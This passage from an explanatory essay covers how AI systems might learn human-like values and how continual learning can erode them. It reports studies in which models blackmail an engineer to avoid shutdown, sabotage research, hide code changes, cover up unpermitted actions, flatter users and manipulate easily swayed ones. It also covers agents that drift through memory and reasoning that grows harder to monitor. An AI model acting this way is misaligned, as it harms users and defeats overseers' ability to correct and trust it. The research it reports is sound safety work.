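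The study provides less evidence about today's assistants. When chatbots played the same game, most averaged less than one immoral action, so there was little left to improve. The raters were also English speakers in the United States, and 1,000 rounds of feedback is far more than a family would give a robot.

A bigger limitation, which follows from the mathematics, is that knowing which actions are alike helps the program learn whatever people reward. If somebody reversed the scores, so that cruelty earned 100 and kindness 0, the same program would learn cruelty about as fast as it learned kindness.

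Developers can also add human-like concepts to a model late in its training. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this for image models in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in November 2025. Image models are better at fine distinctions than broad ones. According to Google DeepMind's summary (2025), they can miss that a car and an aeroplane are both large metal vehicles. One model placed lizards near plants and fruit because of their colour, texture or background.

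The method, AligNet, has three steps:

1. The researchers adjust a large image model to imitate people's choices in an odd-one-out game, in which a player sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong.
2. That "teacher" model plays the game on a huge number of new picture sets.
3. Other models train on the teacher's answers.

The researchers then tested the models on sets of three pictures from very different categories. Before training, the models picked the same odd one out as most people did 36% to 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After training, they did so 66% to 69% of the time, above the 62% agreement among people. The models also became less certain on questions that people took longer to answer. In 32 of 40 comparisons, training made them better at recognising a category from a single example.

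None of these models learned as a child does. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested models trained on Ecoset, a collection of pictures meant to reflect what people encounter in life, and these had severe difficulty matching people's judgments. In this case, models acquired human-like concepts by copying people's answers, not through more lifelike experience. Supporters of human-like learning can fairly reply that still pictures are a poor substitute for a child's experience.

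### Giving a machine social instincts

Steven Byrnes, who doubts that language models can learn new fields by imitation, has the most developed proposal about motives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into two parts. A *learning subsystem* starts out nearly random, like an untrained neural network, and learns during a person's lifetime. A *steering subsystem* trains and directs it. In his account, the steering subsystem contains inborn drives such as hunger, pain and reactions to other people. For example, a child has to learn what a birthday party is but enjoys being liked without being taught to.

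In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes two ways people might make a machine with this kind of brain safe. Designers of a *controlled AGI* choose its goals and build it to pursue them. Assistance games belong on this path. Designers of a *social-instinct AGI* give it something like the inborn drives behind human compassion and friendship, then let it form its own goals. They trust it because they know where its goals come from, even though they didn't choose them. Song-Chun Zhu's plan to give machines their own values is closer to this second path.

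A controlled robot and a social-instinct robot might both leave the garlic out of the resident's dinner. The controlled robot would do so because its designers gave it the aim of protecting the resident, and the social-instinct robot because it finds the thought of the resident falling ill unpleasant.

The main attraction of social instincts is that they have worked at least some of the time. Humans are the only known general intelligences that often care about people, and nobody gave them a written list of goals. They are also good at extending their concern to situations evolution never prepared them for, such as donating a kidney to a stranger.

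Byrnes doesn't think raising an AGI in a loving human family would be enough to give it human-like values. Upbringing works on children partly because of the drives they are born with. A cat raised with just as much affection still won't learn to keep Theo's secret from Aria. If Byrnes is right, human-like learning can't produce human-like values by itself. An AI that lacked those drives but learned continually from its parents might only become very good at predicting them.

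Nobody knows how to write those drives as code. Hunger is comparatively easy, because a designer can connect it to a battery gauge. Sympathy is harder because it has to respond to a thought such as "Aria is upset". The machine forms such concepts as it learns, so its designers don't know beforehand which numbers inside it will represent Aria's feelings. Human brains evidently solve this problem, but Byrnes has only tentative theories of how.

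Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* examines pride, which makes people want to live up to an image of themselves. Children may take pride in knowing all about Disney princesses because older children they admire do, or because they love the films and that love gradually becomes part of how they see themselves. Byrnes thinks the second route helps explain why some people work so hard to find the truth, and would like an AGI to have a similar motive. But the outcome depends on whom the AGI admires and what it enjoys, and its designers would not fully control either.

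A second objection is that people have these instincts and still harm one another. In a 2025 essay, Byrnes traces compassion and dehumanisation to the same drive. If another person's suffering feels bad, helping makes the feeling stop, but so does looking away or deciding that the person doesn't matter. The desire for approval that makes a newcomer follow a family's good customs would also encourage a robot to join in when the family mocks the youngest child. Sympathy might even be inseparable from jealousy or self-interest.

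Human flaws are more dangerous in a powerful AI than in a person. A cruel neighbour has to worry about what other people on the street think and can be in only one place at a time, but an AI with the same flaws could run as a million copies.

Supporters can answer that designers needn't copy everything. They could strengthen sympathy, leave out the love of status, and prevent the machine from switching its sympathy off. That would be better than human nature, but it would require understanding the instincts even more precisely. Byrnes keeps both options open. According to a summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the revised series prioritizes designing reward functions as well as studying social instincts.

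### Explaining instead of raising

Developers of language models have meanwhile tried to teach values with ordinary training. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 models, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop this behavior.

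They first gave Claude Sonnet 4 about 10,000 examples of an AI facing a similar temptation and not giving in. This helped surprisingly little. They then used examples in which the AI also talked through its ethics and values, and these worked much better. The most efficient method didn't put the AI in a dilemma at all. In those examples, a *user* could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asked Claude for advice. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

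| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Good explanations were essential. To produce the advice, Claude wrote an answer, reread the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), and rewrote the answer to match it. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting step, the rate rose to 19%.

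They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was mainly a gap in training. Claude had learned to behave well in conversations, but in the tests it had to act alone with tools. It then fell back on what it had absorbed from the internet, including a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

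This is good evidence that a model can learn values, or at least valued behaviour, without a childhood or social instincts. Explaining a rule worked better than showing it being obeyed, which will be familiar to parents. But the model was trained on three million tokens of ethical advice, about 25 novels' worth, on top of its earlier training data, so this only slightly resembles how humans learn.

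This method also has limits. After training on scenarios that closely resembled the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic has since found frontier models in other simulated settings altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabelling a transcript.

Lindsey (2026), who studies the internals of Anthropic's models, warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

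Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten problems already had good tests, and a household can produce problems nobody has thought to test for.

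evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judges most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. Ordinary training has produced assistants that mostly behave well, with failures serious enough to matter. Nobody can say whether social instincts would do better, because nobody has built a machine that has them.

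### Learning to please

All of these methods are meant to give a model good values before release. If it continues learning afterwards, it has to keep those values despite what people teach it, and people don't always reward what is good for them.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy.

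An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. Expert graders give a frank answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while users give the frank answer 4 and the flattering one 9. If user ratings count for 10% of the reward and expert ratings for the rest, the frank answer scores higher, 7.6 to 6.3. If user ratings count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4.

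Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it released the update. This was an ordinary update that OpenAI controlled and could reverse in about a day. But a robot that learned from each resident separately could develop sycophancy in a hundred million slightly different ways.

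Training on approval can also teach a model to treat some people differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Such behaviour would barely change an average safety score. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad answers helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

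Models can become more sycophantic without any change to their weights. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Shomik Jain and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without these conversations as context. A stored profile of the user usually had the largest effect, making Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to be overly agreeable. Some models became more agreeable even when the context was artificial and had nothing to do with the user. Context made models echo users' political views more only when the models could infer those views.

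With only 38 people, the exact figures are uncertain, but the result points to a problem for human-centric AI. An assistant needs to know the resident to be useful, but it can use the same knowledge to work out what the resident wants to hear. Human friends have this problem too, but a good friend will sometimes say that a business plan is terrible, even though it may make the evening less pleasant. A robot trained on the resident's immediate reactions gets no reward for such honesty unless its designers find a way to account for longer-term effects.

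### Small changes that add up

An agent can also drift without trying to please anyone. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shuai Shao and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or working methods. One coding agent refused about 99% of harmful requests at first, but only about 54% after it had built up a memory of its earlier work. The memory recorded how to get jobs done, and it seems to have made the agent more inclined to do whatever job came next.

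Shao and colleagues also describe a customer-service agent whose records showed that refunds earned high ratings. It began offering refunds to customers who hadn't asked for them. Each refund probably looked like good service, and the problem would show up only in the company's accounts.

Changing the weights carries a similar risk. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a harmless, widely used set of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 5% to more than 30%. The examples rewarded helpfulness and contained few refusals. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* warns that updates to the weights can also turn passing feedback, or a model's own mistakes, into lasting behaviour.

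*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) explains why such changes are hard to catch. If an agent forgets everything after each task, a designer can mostly check one task at a time, and a task should be safe if its instructions are clean and the agent has permission for what it does. But an agent with a memory can do harm today because of something it stored last month. An old summary may override what it has just seen, or a stored password may keep giving it access after the owner wanted it to end. An attacker can also plant a false note in an ordinary conversation, and the note may do nothing until a relevant situation comes up.

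### Yesterday's safety test

Companies test a model before release, and the results describe the weights they tested. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, argue that for a model in use, the main drawback of continual learning is "loss of certification" rather than computing time. A released model accumulates benchmark results, safety reviews and sometimes an outside approval. Any ordinary update to its weights produces a different model, so somebody has to repeat the checks.

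The risk builds up even if each update is very safe. Suppose a robot retrains every night and each update has a 0.1% chance of damaging something important. If the updates are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%.

Liu and colleagues' remedy relies on the way companies compress models. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, which amounts to rounding it. If the permitted values were 0.1 apart, for example, anything between 0.25 and 0.35 would be stored as 0.3. Their method adds new knowledge by changing weights only within these ranges, so rounding the updated weights gives back exactly the released model. The update is a separate file that the owner can remove.

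This makes updates reversible, but it doesn't make the updated model safe. Liu and colleagues say the original safety checks don't carry over to it. Small movements within the rounding space can add up and noticeably change the model's behaviour. In one cycle of six updates, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell by 13.7 points.

Removing an update also can't undo what the model did in the meantime. If the robot has told Aria about the slideshow, restoring last week's weights won't make her forget it.

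Another option is to keep the weights fixed and control what the system may do with its notes. Ding and colleagues propose five rules for stored information, which a household robot could follow like this:

- A note must not gain authority over time. "Theo likes the window open" should not become permission to unlock the window at night.
- A note must stay with the people and tasks it was meant for, so Theo's secret never reaches Aria's conversations.
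- When someone deletes a note, the robot must also delete summaries and copies based on it.
- The robot must keep a record of where each note came from.
- If a note turns out to be wrong, the robot must be able to trace what it did because of it.

These rules are sensible and much easier to enforce on a file of notes than on billions of weights, but most of them haven't been built. The 435 works that Ding and colleagues reviewed paid more attention to storing and finding information than to controlling or removing it, and the ability to undo its effects was the rarest. The rules also wouldn't have stopped the refunds, since the notes about customer ratings were accurate and came from the right source. To prevent the refunds, the company would have needed to set a limit that no memory could change.

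If a robot is going to be in a hundred million homes, it seems safer to let it learn freely about who cycles and who is allergic to garlic, but to require a company's approval and new tests before anything changes its views on honesty. This would make the robot deliberately unlike a person. Experience changes people's principles as well as their knowledge, and their friends often welcome that. The robot's principles can't be fully separated from what it learns at home, because what counts as honest or kind partly depends on the family.

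Regular testing can catch some of what gets through. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a release and give more weight to testers' impressions. But each test covers only a fault somebody has already thought of, and a model can pass one and still misbehave elsewhere, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

Developers can also monitor a model while it works. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or program can read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore wants to monitor the activity inside the network directly. Continual learning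 could also make this harder, because each change to the weights may change what that activity means. Developers would then need to recheck their monitors after each change.
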